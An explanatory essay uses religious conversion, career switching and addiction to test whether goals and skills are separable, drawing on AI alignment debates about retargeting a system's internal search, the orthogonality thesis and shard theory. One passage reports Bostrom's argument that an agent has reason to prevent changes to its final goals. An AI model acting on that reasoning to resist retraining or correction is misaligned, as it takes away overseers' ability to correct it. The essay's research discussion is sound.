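# Human goal change as a test of whether goals and skills are separable: conversion, career switching and addiction

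## What it means for goals and skills to come apart

Human goal change is a lasting change in what a person wants from life, as when someone converts to a religion, joins or leaves an extremist movement, comes to support a country they once worked against, or becomes addicted to a drug. Such changes can help test whether goals and skills are separable. If a mind works like a planner that accepts any goal, a person should pursue a new goal about as ably as they pursued the old one. If people form their values and skills together, a change in what they want should also disturb their skills.

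The question in this form comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts online as johnswentworth, proposed "retargeting the search". If researchers could read the insides of a trained AI system well enough, they could find the part that searches for plans and point it at a goal of their choosing. In the comments Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a part. He then asked whether someone who understood an adult's brain and could edit it could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected the answer to be "no", while Wentworth expected basically "yes", though he thought the result would be quite different from a human.

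Wentworth's main reason was that people already take on more or less arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. He granted that most people rely mostly on cached behaviour, meaning responses that worked before and are reused without fresh planning, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would pursue it with a single-mindedness that normal people lack. Shah accepted that the planner Wentworth had in mind was a plausible design for a learned program, but still expected minds to be closely tuned to the domains they had learned in, with search playing a smaller part. Neither mentioned people who had changed what they wanted. Wentworth has kept to the idea for AI. The last step in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly statement of research strategy, is still to find a good target among a system's internal concepts and retarget the search.

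Nobody can edit a brain in the way Shah imagined. Conversion, defection and addiction are the closest natural cases, but they are rough substitutes because they often take years and change much besides the goal.

### Aims, skills and search

A final aim is something a person wants for its own sake. Writers on AI usually call it a terminal goal. An instrumental aim is something a person wants because it serves another aim. In the short reference entry *Terminal vs instrumental*, someone who enjoys chocolate wants to eat it without looking to any further consequence, whereas people get into cars because they want to be somewhere else. The same aim can be both. A gardener may grow vegetables for the table and also because she likes growing them. The University of Hong Kong's teaching material *Intrinsic values* allows for this. Under its definition, a thing has intrinsic value if it has value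 regardless of whether it is also useful as a means.

Instrumental aims come with unstated limits that final aims lack. The essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* describes a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The cook has no cocoa, so getting some becomes an instrumental aim, but the cook must not smash the eggs on the way to the shop, because the cake needs them. The final aim of baking the cake has no such limits, so the cook does not mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Two people with different final aims can therefore do the same task differently, because each is protecting different things while they work.

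A skill is a learned ability to bring about a kind of result reliably. Someone who parks in a tight space at the first attempt nine times in ten has the skill, but a single success isn't enough. Because the definition concerns what a person can do, a boxer who becomes a pacifist and never throws another punch may have kept the skill entirely.

Retargetable search is a planning process that can look for ways to reach any of a wide range of goals. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a follow-up to the exchange with Shah, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. For example, a route planner can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, or between two other cities, with no change to its workings. The post also describes a person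 planning a trip to the grocery store, who first looks for a free slot in a crowded calendar and then picks whichever shop is close to where they will be. That person could plan a visit to the dentist in the same way.

As johnswentworth points out, search is only part of competence. Competence also requires gathering information, building a picture of the situation and carrying out the plan. A person with a perfectly retargetable search could therefore still do badly at a new goal because they lack the knowledge or practice.

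Separability is the degree to which a person's final aims can change while their skills stay equally usable. A locksmith who turns to burglary can presumably still open locks as well as before, so separability would be high for that skill. A comedian who stops caring whether people laugh might also lose their comic timing, in which case separability would be low. There is no reason to expect separability to be the same for all of a person's skills.

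### Why a new task is not a new aim

The follow-up post opens with Benito, whose job over a couple of years included twelve very different tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. He did most of them only once, and did a decent job. This is good evidence that people can plan for unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence on Shah's question, because nothing suggests that Benito's final aims changed from one task to the next.

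Paid work in general has this structure. Suppose a woman drives a delivery van to support her children, and the firm then moves her to the telephone desk at the same wage. Her tasks change and she needs different skills, but she still wants the same things for their own sake, and she would leave either job just as readily if the wage stopped. The essay on instrumental goals gives a similar example of a restaurant chef whose only final aim is the restaurant's long-term success. When one customer orders a chocolate cake and the next orders something else, the chef takes on a new instrumental aim with each order, while the final aim stays the same.

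Wentworth made the same distinction when Shah pressed him. A planner that breaks a big problem into smaller ones has to run its own search repeatedly on new subproblems, and Wentworth wanted to leave those searches unchanged. He wanted to replace only the "outermost call", the goal at the top that all the smaller searches serve, which in human terms is the final aim. He and Shah disagreed about whether a mind that handles new subproblems so easily would handle a new outermost goal equally well. A person's ability to run varied errands doesn't show which of them is right.

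### Four kinds of change

A person's final aim may stay or change, and so may their tasks, which gives four combinations.

| | Tasks stay the same | Tasks change |
|---|---|---|
| **Final aim stays the same** | An employee who moves to another employer and does the same job there | A displaced worker, whose job has disappeared and who takes up different work for the same reasons as before |
| **Final aim changes** | A scientist who takes up the cause of a new state and continues the same research for it | A convert in a new role, such as a bookkeeper who becomes a missionary |

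The scientist belongs in the bottom row only if they have really come to want the new state to prosper, because that is a new final aim. If they wanted all along to do the research, and would do it for any government that provided a laboratory, they have only changed employer and belong in the top row.

The most striking stories about changed lives tend to come from the bottom right, where everything changes at once, and for that reason they are hard to learn from. A missionary who used to be a good bookkeeper and is now a poor preacher may be suffering from a change of heart, or may just be new to preaching. Telling these apart takes a comparison with someone who is equally new to the work and has had no change of heart. So the quantity to look for is a difference between two losses:

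*effect of the change of aim = (loss of performance when aim and tasks both change) − (loss of performance when only tasks change)*

Each loss is performance before the change minus performance a fixed time after it, measured on a common scale. Ideally both groups move from the same old kind of work to the same new kind, so that any oddity in the scale affects both alike.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose two groups of warehouse managers both average 80 points out of 100 on a measure of how well they run their operation. One group loses its jobs when the warehouse closes and takes new ones organising relief deliveries, for the wage. A year later they average 58, a loss of 22 points. The other group converts to a religion and leaves to organise relief deliveries for its mission, which they now see as the purpose of their lives. A year later they average 52, a loss of 28 points. The effect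 of the change of aim is 28 − 22 = 6 points. Someone who looked only at the converts would have attributed all 28 points to the conversion, although 22 of them come from starting a new job.

If skills serve a new final aim about as well as the old one (the swappable-goal view), the difference should be close to zero. If values and competences form together and so change together (the co-shaping view), it should be large. A third, partial view is that some components of competence carry over and others do not. An overall score is of little use for testing this view, so the managers would need separate marks for, say, scheduling the lorries and judging which requests for help are urgent. A difference near zero on scheduling and a large one on judging urgency would support the partial view.

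The difference could also be negative, with the converts doing better than the displaced workers. Job performance depends on effort as well as skill, and people who have just found their purpose may work longer hours, so this result would not show that faith improves logistics skill. A timed exercise in which everyone has a reason to try hard would measure skill better than results on the job.

A second comparison, using the left-hand column of the table, subtracts the loss of the employee who only changed employer from the scientist's loss. Its advantage is that nobody has to learn a new job, but it tests only the skills that the old work already used. A new aim that requires the same tasks may also be unusually close to the old aim.

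### What gets in the way

The most familiar problem is a selection effect, a misleading result that arises because the people who change already differed from those who do not. Suppose that the managers who later converted were going through divorces or illness, and that their work was already getting worse by 6 points a year. The whole effect in the invented example would then have been under way before any of them changed their minds. Selection can also hide a real loss from the change of aim if the mission recruits only the most capable managers, who will pick up the new work faster than other people would. It helps to compare converts with people who went through the same crisis without converting. Repeated measurements from before the change also help, but they do not exist for most of the lives that anyone would want to study.

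Changes of setting are harder to deal with because they accompany the change of aim and often result from it. A convert leaves old colleagues behind. A scientist who defects to another state may lose a laboratory, a staff and the use of a native language. These losses would hurt performance even if the person's goals had stayed the same. This matters especially because johnswentworth, who is sympathetic to retargeting, holds that the shortcuts people use in planning depend far more on the environment than on the goal. A supporter of swappable goals can therefore attribute a drop in performance to the new surroundings, while a supporter of co-shaping attributes it to the new values. In the invented case, we could separate these explanations by looking at the mission's hired staff, who work with the same few lorries but for the wage. Without such a comparison group, a change of setting will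 usually make the co-shaping view look better supported than it is.

Then there is the doubt whether the final aim changed at all. Economists have a well-developed version of it. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that it is useful to treat people's tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next, and to look for changed costs wherever behaviour changes. Their leading example is the person who hears a lot of good music and comes to want more of it. In their model people do not want concerts or records as such. They want "appreciation", M, which they produce from time spent listening, t, and an accumulated stock of musical skill, S:

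*M = M(t, S)*

Earlier appreciation adds to S. As S grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time and the person consumes more of it, though the function that describes what they want has not changed. Stigler and Becker treated heroin the same way with the sign reversed, so that past use lowers the yield of the next dose. On this account, what looked like a new want is a skill gained or lost, which makes it hard to observe wants and skills separately.

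Stigler and Becker said that their thesis cannot be proved directly and should be judged by how useful it is, so it is not a finding that tastes are fixed. A theorist with enough freedom to invent hidden objects of desire can fit constant tastes to nearly any life. There is also an obvious physical route by which heroin could alter the desire itself.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, noted that in standard theory, people revise only their derived preferences, the ones over actions, when they learn something new about the likely results. Their fundamental preferences, over outcomes, stay fixed. In Dietrich and List's model, a preference depends on which properties of the options currently matter to the person. Someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich. Formally, if *M* is the set of properties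 that matter, a person likes *x* at least as much as *y* when the properties in *M* that *x* has rank at least as high as those that *y* has. In one of their examples, the properties are sweetness and healthiness, and healthiness ranks higher. When both matter, the person prefers a healthy cake that is not sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. If only sweetness matters, the preference reverses, even though the ranking of properties has not changed.

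That person's aims changed if we go by their ranking of the cakes, but not if we go by their underlying ranking of properties. The ranking of outcomes seems the better guide for comparing skills, because skills have to bring about outcomes. Still, it matters in practice whether the underlying aims changed. Suppose a convert wanted company and standing all along and found them in a church. The church is then a new means, the convert belongs in the top row of the table, and their undiminished ability shows only what Benito's errands had already shown. Mistaking a new means for a new goal always makes goals look more swappable than they are. The best available protection is to prefer cases in which people made a real sacrifice by giving up the old aim while they could still have pursued it, and kept to the new one when it brought them nothing they had previously valued.

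## The case that skills serve whatever goal they are given

The view that skills serve whatever goal they are given draws on Greek philosophers, who noticed that someone who knows how to cause something usually also knows how to prevent it. A skill therefore does not determine what its owner will use it for. The view also draws on much later writers on AI, who described how a planner could use the same mechanism to work towards almost any goal.

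### Skill as a power for opposites

In Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus holds that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, and he agrees with Socrates that in peacetime a just man is most useful for keeping money safe. Socrates then argues that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at spreading it unnoticed. He concludes that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it, so a just man who is good at guarding money must be good at stealing it. Polemarchus replies that he no longer knows what he meant.

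Some of these examples are better than others. Containing a disease and deliberately spreading it both require knowing how it is transmitted. But blocking a punch and throwing one are different movements, and a boxer could practise one and neglect the other. Similarly, a night watchman may know where a burglar would get in and still be unable to pick the lock.

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that lying reliably takes the same knowledge as telling the truth reliably. He asks Hippias, a travelling teacher who is proud of his arithmetic, about three times seven hundred. Hippias could give the right answer faster than anyone, but he would also be the best at giving wrong answers. An ignorant person who tried to lie might say 2,100 by accident, while Hippias could avoid it every time. Socrates goes on to runners who run slowly on purpose, archers who miss on purpose and doctors who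 harm patients on purpose, and argues that people who fail deliberately are better at the activity than those who can't help it.

He then treats justice in the same way and concludes that whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he cannot accept it either, although the same argument works for arithmetic. A natural explanation is that being just includes wanting certain things, whereas being good at arithmetic does not. If so, the argument supports high separability for arithmetic and archery, but it can't be extended to traits that include an aim.

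In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle gave a reason why skills have this double use. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. Medical knowledge is an account of what health is, and disease is the absence of health, so one account covers both. A doctor cannot make the same patient well and ill at once, so something besides the knowledge must determine which result the doctor produces. Aristotle called this "desire or will". His view is close to the modern picture of a planner that receives its goal as a separate input.

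Aristotle did not think medicine's power to heal and its power to cause disease were on a par, since medicine concerns health by its nature and disease only incidentally. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, argues that such skills are therefore not truly two-sided. On this reading, a doctor can cause disease only because he can cause health, and when he causes disease he is not acting as a doctor. Grgić also limits the argument to crafts and teachable knowledge. A builder acts from both a body of knowledge and a separate desire, but a virtue such as friendliness cannot be divided in this way. Aristotle's account of practical wisdom supports the opposing case, because it ties good judgement to good character.

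The asymmetry barely weakens the swappable-goal view, because medical training still makes a poisoner more dangerous. A bigger limitation is that health and disease are opposite states of the body, so a doctor who turns from curing patients to harming them needs the same knowledge. The argument gives no reason to expect that this knowledge will help a doctor who comes to care only about spreading a religion.

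Augustine, a convert, had taught rhetoric before he became a Christian bishop. In *On Christian Doctrine*, he observed that eloquence is "available for both sides" and asked why good people did not study it, since otherwise liars would speak briefly, clearly and plausibly while the defenders of truth bored their listeners. Earlier in the book, he explained that a short, clear narrative is effective and variety keeps people's attention whether the cause is true or false, and that people discovered these rules rather than inventing them. The rules are facts about listeners, so they still apply when an orator changes sides.

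Augustine compared learned converts to the Israelites, who took gold and silver from Egypt and put it to better use. He wanted converts to keep what was useful in pagan learning and leave its superstitions behind. His own career as a preacher suggests that at least skill in rhetoric can survive a conversion. But he was an exceptionally gifted speaker, and nobody measured his persuasiveness before and after he converted.

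### A planner with a changeable goal

The modern argument extends the idea from opposite goals to unrelated ones. It starts from how general-purpose search handles subproblems. In johnswentworth's route example, the planner gets from Los Angeles to Seattle by looking for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento, using the same method with a different end point. Such a planner has to accept many goals because it constantly sets itself new ones.

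He also thinks that evolution and machine training should favour this design, because both tend to favour compact solutions and one reusable search is more compact than a separate planner for every kind of subproblem. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that creatures often face dangers for which they cannot have memorised a response, which creates direct pressure for generality, and johnswentworth agreed. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, was largely persuaded by the post but rejected the compactness argument for machine learning as it stood in 2022. These are reasons to expect general search in a mind, but we would still need evidence from people to know how much of their competence depends on it.

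No planner can examine every possible plan, so it needs heuristics, rules of thumb that direct it to promising options. If each goal required its own heuristics, a person with a new goal would have to start learning again. johnswentworth argues that there are general ways to produce heuristics, of which relaxation is the best understood. In relaxation, the planner ignores most of the constraints on a problem, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one.

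His example is a maze. If we ignore the walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate. The real path can't be shorter than this, so the straight-line distance gives a minimum for how far there is left to go. A standard method called A* (pronounced "A star") adds this minimum to the distance already covered:

*estimated length of route = distance walked so far + straight-line distance still to go*

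The search always continues from the place with the lowest total, which is the distance travelled to reach it plus the straight-line distance from it to the exit. Suppose we start at (0, 0), with distances in metres, and the exit is at (6, 8). We have explored two corridors, one that took us 7 metres to a junction at (3, 4) and another that took us 6 metres to a junction at (6, 0). The straight-line distances from these junctions to the exit are 5 and 8 metres, so the totals are 7 + 5 = 12 and 6 + 8 = 14, and we continue from (3, 4). If the exit is at (12, −8) instead, the straight-line distances are 15 and 10 metres, the totals are 22 and 16, and we continue from (6, 0). Changing only the exit's position in the calculation made us choose a different corridor.

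johnswentworth expects many human heuristics to be like this because physical laws, human laws, money and time limit nearly everything a person might try to do. A busy shopper who later finds religion and wants to organise a pilgrimage will still have to start with the calendar.

However, as johnswentworth notes, straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, so a person whose new goal takes them into a very different activity may still need new shortcuts. Some shortcuts also have the goal built into them. A chess program saves time by estimating how likely each position is to lead to a win. If we told it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, it could still search through the legal moves, but its estimates would still measure the chance of winning. The swappable-goal view is stronger if an expert's shortcuts are mostly like straight-line distance, where the goal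 is an input, than if they are mostly like the chess program's estimates. The maze example shows that reusable shortcuts exist, but not how common they are in people.

### Why the orthogonality thesis is not enough

The swappable-goal view is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim in the study of AI risk. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any final goal is possible in principle for a mind, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Under this thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* describes the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, so training a very capable system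 does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

The thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that anyone could replace an existing mind's goal, and Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. Armstrong defended a version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* and made this distinction more explicit. He argued that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, but declined to argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

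Armstrong opens by comparing great scientists: the left-wing Oppenheimer with the right-wing von Neumann, and the humane Darwin with the vindictive Newton. But each of them may have developed his abilities around his own concerns, so the comparison does not show how well Newton would have worked with Darwin's. Similarly, intelligence and native language vary more or less independently, since some speakers of Finnish are clever and some are not, and the same is true of Korean. It does not follow that a Finnish poet could switch to Korean and write equally good poems.

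Some of Armstrong's other arguments bear more directly on humans. If an agent has a separate utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, a programmer can replace the formula. Armstrong grants that humans do not have this design. He imagines taking a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives and replacing that aim with making paperclips, but calls the idea "more speculative". He also notes that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, with no loss of intelligence or ability. As he says, the person's final aim is then to avoid being shot, so only their tasks have changed.

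His best argument here is about prediction. Any good planner must be able to foresee the consequences of its actions, and it would be odd if this general ability disappeared when the planner's goal changed. This seems right for forecasting in a narrow sense, since an engineer who can predict when a river will flood can presumably still do so after joining a monastery. It is less clear that people would keep noticing the right things to forecast after their goals changed.

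Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the orthogonality thesis roughly as follows. An action in the real world has far too many possible consequences for any planner to check, which is a form of the frame problem. Values limit an intelligent system's attention to what is relevant, so in Heylighen's view a system with intelligence separated from values would face an unmanageable search. Shortcuts like the one in the maze may be part of an answer, since they narrow the search for many goals at once. The objection also seems stronger against a mind with a single bare goal than against a convert, who usually takes on a new set of values that could direct attention.

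If people could change their final goals without losing any skill, the orthogonality thesis would hold at least for the range of goals that people have. But the thesis could still be true even if no adult could do this.

### What should happen when people change their aims

The swappable-goal view leads to several testable predictions about people whose final aims change.

| What we should see | What would count against the view |
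|---|---|
| People who keep the same tasks do them as well as before, when everyone has a reason to try hard. | They get worse at those tasks, while similar people who kept their aims do not. |
| On new tasks, they learn as fast as equally inexperienced people whose aims stayed the same. | They are still behind after the same amount of practice. |
| Most losses come from new surroundings. Someone who changes aims and stays put loses little. | People lose skill in familiar surroundings, with the same tools and colleagues. |
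| People who turn against an old aim can use what they learned in its service. A guard who turns to theft is an unusually good thief. | They do no better than newcomers. |
| Early mistakes look like old habits, and people avoid them when they stop to think. | People go on making poor judgements with good information and plenty of time. |

The view doesn't explain why final aims change. Bostrom argued that an agent normally has reason to prevent such changes, because a future self with different goals will not work toward the present ones. He added that people often seem happy to let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. People may therefore differ from the ideal planner in the argument, which has one clear goal until somebody replaces it.

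Supporters of the view also have to allow for stored habits, since Wentworth conceded that most people act from them most of the time. Some habits should stay useful after a goal changes. Wentworth describes stored solutions to common subproblems as a way to speed up search for many different goals, and someone who has learned to book a hall or balance a budget can do it for a revival meeting as well as a trade fair. Other habits contain a judgement about what is worth doing. A salesman who becomes a monk may go on sizing up every visitor as a customer, and he will have to correct himself by slow, deliberate thought.

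Even if skills can serve any goal, we should expect people to do worse for a while after their goals change, because old habits persist. This makes the view harder to test, since a supporter can blame almost any loss in performance on those habits. A fair test would require researchers to decide beforehand how long the habits may last, and to check whether the losses shrink when people have time to plan.

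The concession also limits how much skill the view can lead us to expect will survive a change of goal. Much of experts' speed and accuracy may come from stored knowledge rather than fresh reasoning. A chess master who had to calculate every move from the rules would still understand the game but would play far worse. Likewise, a person whose goals changed could still plan well but lose much of the skill that made them worth recruiting.

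## The case that values and competences are formed together

Aristotle thought that a doctor's knowledge could serve health or disease, but that some competence depends on good character. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he described cleverness as the ability to find and carry out the steps towards any aim, which deserves praise if the aim is good and amounts to villainy if it is bad. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge well how to act and live, includes cleverness, but Aristotle concluded that nobody can have it without being good.

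Cleverness is skill at achieving whatever goal a person has, so it resembles a planner whose goal can be changed. On the view that values and competences are formed together, much of human competence is more like practical wisdom, which depends on what a person values, so people who come to want different things will also notice, judge and plan differently. Supporters of the view need to show that this is true of ordinary skills and doesn't just follow from the definition of practical wisdom.

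### Caring and noticing

Aristotle's argument depends on perception. He compared practical judgement to an eye, which experience trains but which cannot develop properly without virtue. A man corrupted by pleasure no longer sees what he should be acting for, so he may reason efficiently from the wrong starting point. But Aristotle said that pleasure and pain distort beliefs about what to do, not the belief that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, so a corrupted man would presumably keep his knowledge of geometry.

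Aristotle also answered the puzzle about deliberate failure in Plato's *Hippias Minor*. In a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who can't help it, but in practical wisdom, the person who does so on purpose is worse. For example, someone who deliberately gives a friend ruinous advice is not showing good judgement about friendship.

The claim that values and competences are formed together is partly true by definition, because practical wisdom, like justice in Plato's dialogue, includes an aim. The claim becomes testable when we apply it to what people notice. Suppose a head teacher stops caring about her pupils and comes to care only about the school's exam ranking. She may then fail to notice that one boy has gone quiet. If she began noticing unhappy children again as soon as she was offered a bonus for it, she had only stopped looking. If she tried hard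 and still missed them, she would have lost the skill along with the concern.

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in first-century Rome, made a similar claim about that skill, which Augustine later called available to both sides. In Book XII of *The Orator's Education*, he adopted Cato's definition of an orator as a good man skilled in speaking, and argued that only a good man could be a perfect orator. He thought greed and envy occupy the mind even in sleep and leave too little attention for such a demanding art. A bad man also has to say things he does not believe, and Quintilian expected the pretence to show. Elsewhere he advised speakers to feel an emotion themselves before trying to stir it in a judge.

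That advice weakens his case, because he added that speakers can produce the feeling by vividly imagining the scene, which an actor can do without any change in values. Quintilian also considered that a bad man might be supremely eloquent, and replied that he would still not call him an orator, which makes his claim true only by definition. His point about sincerity is more useful, because a priest who has lost his faith but keeps preaching might become less persuasive, although his task and congregation are the same.

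### Learning to value something

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people acquire new values. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet be acting on a full appreciation of it, since that is what she hopes to gain. Callard holds that she acts on "proleptic" reasons, meaning that she has a partial grasp of the value and expects to gain a better one. By contrast, an ambitious person who wants to be rich already knows well enough what he wants.

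The music student's learning to hear is hard to separate from her coming to care. As she learns to follow a theme through a symphony, she discovers what there is to enjoy in it, and the enjoyment makes her listen more closely. Stigler and Becker described a similar listener as someone with constant tastes and a growing stock of musical skill. They disagree with Callard about whether the student has a new value, but on both accounts her skill and her desire to listen grow together.

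If Callard is right, someone with a new aim may pursue it clumsily, even if their technique is sound, because they do not yet know quite what they are after. A recent convert who wants to live a holy life might imitate the outward habits of devout people and miss the point of them. But the same account gives converts a later advantage over people who do not value the activity for itself. A person who writes concert reviews only for the wage may never learn to hear what an enthusiast hears, however long they both practise.

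But Callard's account is mainly about gaining values, and people who lose those values may keep the skills they learned. For example, a critic who has grown bored with opera can presumably still hear when a tenor is flat.

### From reward to values

Shard theory offers a mechanism by which values and know-how could grow together. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed it in 2022. They assumed that people learn most of the brain's circuits from scratch, by predicting what they will sense and by repeating what brings reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The process runs roughly as follows:

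1. A person tells a joke, the friend smiles, and the person's reward system responds.
2. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or thinking of the joke. Researchers call this step credit assignment.
3. The strengthening spreads to similar thoughts in similar situations. The result is a "shard", an influence on choice that is active around friends and mostly idle during, say, a tax return.
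4. As the person learns more about the world, the shard begins to favour whole plans that lead to time with friends. Other shards may favour different plans, and the person's choice depends on how strongly each one pulls.
5. Acting on the plan brings more smiles, which strengthen the shard further.

The smile in this example made the person fonder of the friend's company and a little better at choosing jokes. After many years of such events, the person would have values and social skills that had never existed separately.

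In 2023, Pope told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that people use their values to compare plans, but that values also influence which plans come to mind. Someone who thinks about getting their mother out of a burning building will first imagine firefighters carrying her to safety. They are unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out.

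Pope thinks values affect predictions too. People tend to predict that if an experimenter penalises groups of beetles for growing too large, the beetles will nobly restrain their own breeding, which gets the evolutionary biology wrong. This complicates Armstrong's argument that the ability to predict should survive a change of goal. If values influence predictions, a change of values could improve some predictions and worsen others.

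Filan objected that many of the ideas that come to mind are just things we have done before or would find easy, and he asked whether anything in the mind's structure separates these from values. Pope answered "sort of" and said the main difference is which traits we and other people endorse. A Python programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but most people would not take one that made them a less good person. This distinction leaves open whether the brain stores the two kinds of trait differently, and a test of separability depends on that.

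In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to respond to a particular signal. But ErisApprentice found that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local in the brain. This matters particularly for conversion, because a person who decides after an argument that God exists may revise many of their aims at once, without a separate reward for each.

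### Knowledge that fits one goal

The alignment researcher Mark Xu made a different argument in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth's 2022 post about retargeting the search. The example of a chess program switched from winning to keeping pawns is his, and he had Stockfish in mind. After the switch, Stockfish would lose the use of its estimates of the chance of winning and its endgame table, a stored record of the best play once few pieces remain. Someone would probably have to compute the whole table again. Xu expected that finding equally good shortcuts for keeping pawns would take an entirely separate learning process.

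He also thought that shortcuts multiply the speed of a search, so losing them slows it greatly. For example, suppose a player has 30 legal moves in each position and looks six moves ahead, counting both sides. Checking every sequence means examining 30⁶ = 729,000,000 final positions. If experience narrows the choice to three promising moves each time, the number falls to 3⁶ = 729. Without that experience, examining 729 positions would not cover even two moves ahead, because 30² = 900.

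Wentworth largely accepted that specialised shortcuts have this advantage, but replied that a system built around them would not be generally intelligent. Xu pointed out that people are generally intelligent and still far better at some things than others, such as climbing mountains compared with playing the board game Go, or seeking status compared with making large cubes of iron. The maze example shows that some shortcuts take any goal as an input, so the disagreement is partly about how much of a person's expertise consists of such shortcuts.

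However, Xu's engine example shows how hard it is to pursue a new kind of result, which people often have to do without changing their final aims. It does not settle what happens when those aims change. A chess master whom a sponsor paid to keep pawns would have the same trouble as one who had come to love pawns for their own sake, so the change of aim would have no effect of its own. Conversely, a master who stops playing for fame and starts playing to raise money for a church still has to win, and his knowledge of how to win is just as useful.

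Rohin Shah's argument in the same comments applies more directly to a change of values. Shah noted that a mind with limited computing power can compare only a few of the possible plans, perhaps ten or perhaps a million, so most of its success depends on the process that produced those plans. If Pope is right that values help to produce them, a change of values could affect performance even when the task stays the same. For example, a trial lawyer who has come to care more about reconciliation than winning, but has not yet left the job, may no longer think of the most damaging question.

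### The objection from behaviour genetics

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He relied on studies of heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. The family environment that siblings share typically had a negligible effect. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40% and added that moral and religious values are heritable too. He also argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and learning did the rest, but for many traits it rises.

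Pope replied that he had never meant to deny this and would have guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. The theory is about how genes can have such effects, given that they cannot encode where a particular brain will store a concept such as death. Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain had influenced the theory, explained why heritability might rise with age. A child may have an inborn disposition to find authoritarian ideas appealing but grow up without hearing any. As an adult, she meets more people, reads more widely and eventually finds the ideas that suit her.

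These replies seem enough to save the general idea that reward shapes values, but they make the theory harder to test, since it now fits almost any level of heritability. Miller's evidence still weakens the co-shaping view somewhat. If a person's values partly reflect inborn dispositions, they did not come entirely from the events that taught the person their skills. But heritability concerns differences between people, so it cannot show what happens to one person's skills when their aims change. It does make selection effects more likely. Miller listed leaving a religion among the heritable traits, so people who leave may have differed from birth from those who stay.

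### Whether a shared origin keeps them together

Values and skills could form through the same events, and one could still change later without the other. A girl may learn to read because it pleases her father, and still read easily long after she stops caring what he thinks. To argue that an adult who loses the value would also lose the skill, the co-shaping view needs something that still connects them, beyond their shared origin.

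A value and a skill might be the same learned response. If a salesman's liking for a sale and his sense of when to close it are a single learned reaction to a customer's hesitation, anything that removes the liking should damage the timing immediately. Alternatively, caring about something might keep people practising and paying attention, in which case the skill would survive a change in values at first and fade over months or years. Or the skill might remain intact but no longer be triggered by the same situations, and a reminder or a good incentive should then bring it back. Only the first possibility makes the skill inseparable from the value. The second is ordinary forgetting, which also happens to people who stop practising for other reasons.

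Shard theory's implications here are mixed. One of its two authors guessed that even advanced shards do not have private models of the world. If so, a new value could draw on everything the person already knows. A planner that serves many learned values would fit this well. A commenter disagreed because people in a bad mood remember bad events more easily, which suggests that what we know depends partly on which feelings are active. On that account, a convert might still have old know-how but find it harder to recall.

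There is also evidence that an animal can immediately use old knowledge to pursue a new want. Rats that are short of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. Their bodies seem to create the want without further reward and learning, and the rats can immediately use what they already know about the signal. Participants in the discussion of shard theory raised this as a difficulty for the theory. Hunger for salt is much simpler than a religion or a political cause, so the example counts only against the claim that wants and knowledge must always change together.

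### What to look for

The co-shaping view is vague until its supporters say which skills should suffer and for how long. In a reasonably strong form, it reverses several predictions of the swappable-goal view and adds some of its own:

- **Familiar work should suffer.** People who change their aims but keep their tasks should get worse at the parts that depend on noticing what they used to care about. It would count against the view if a strong incentive quickly restored their old performance.
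- **New work should show an extra loss.** People with a new aim should at first do worse than equally inexperienced people who took up the work for a wage. Callard's account allows converts to overtake the others later, so researchers would have to say beforehand when they expect this.
- **More distant aims should cost more.** A doctor who moves from one patients' charity to another should lose less than one who comes to care only about money. If the distance between the aims makes no difference, the loss probably has another cause.
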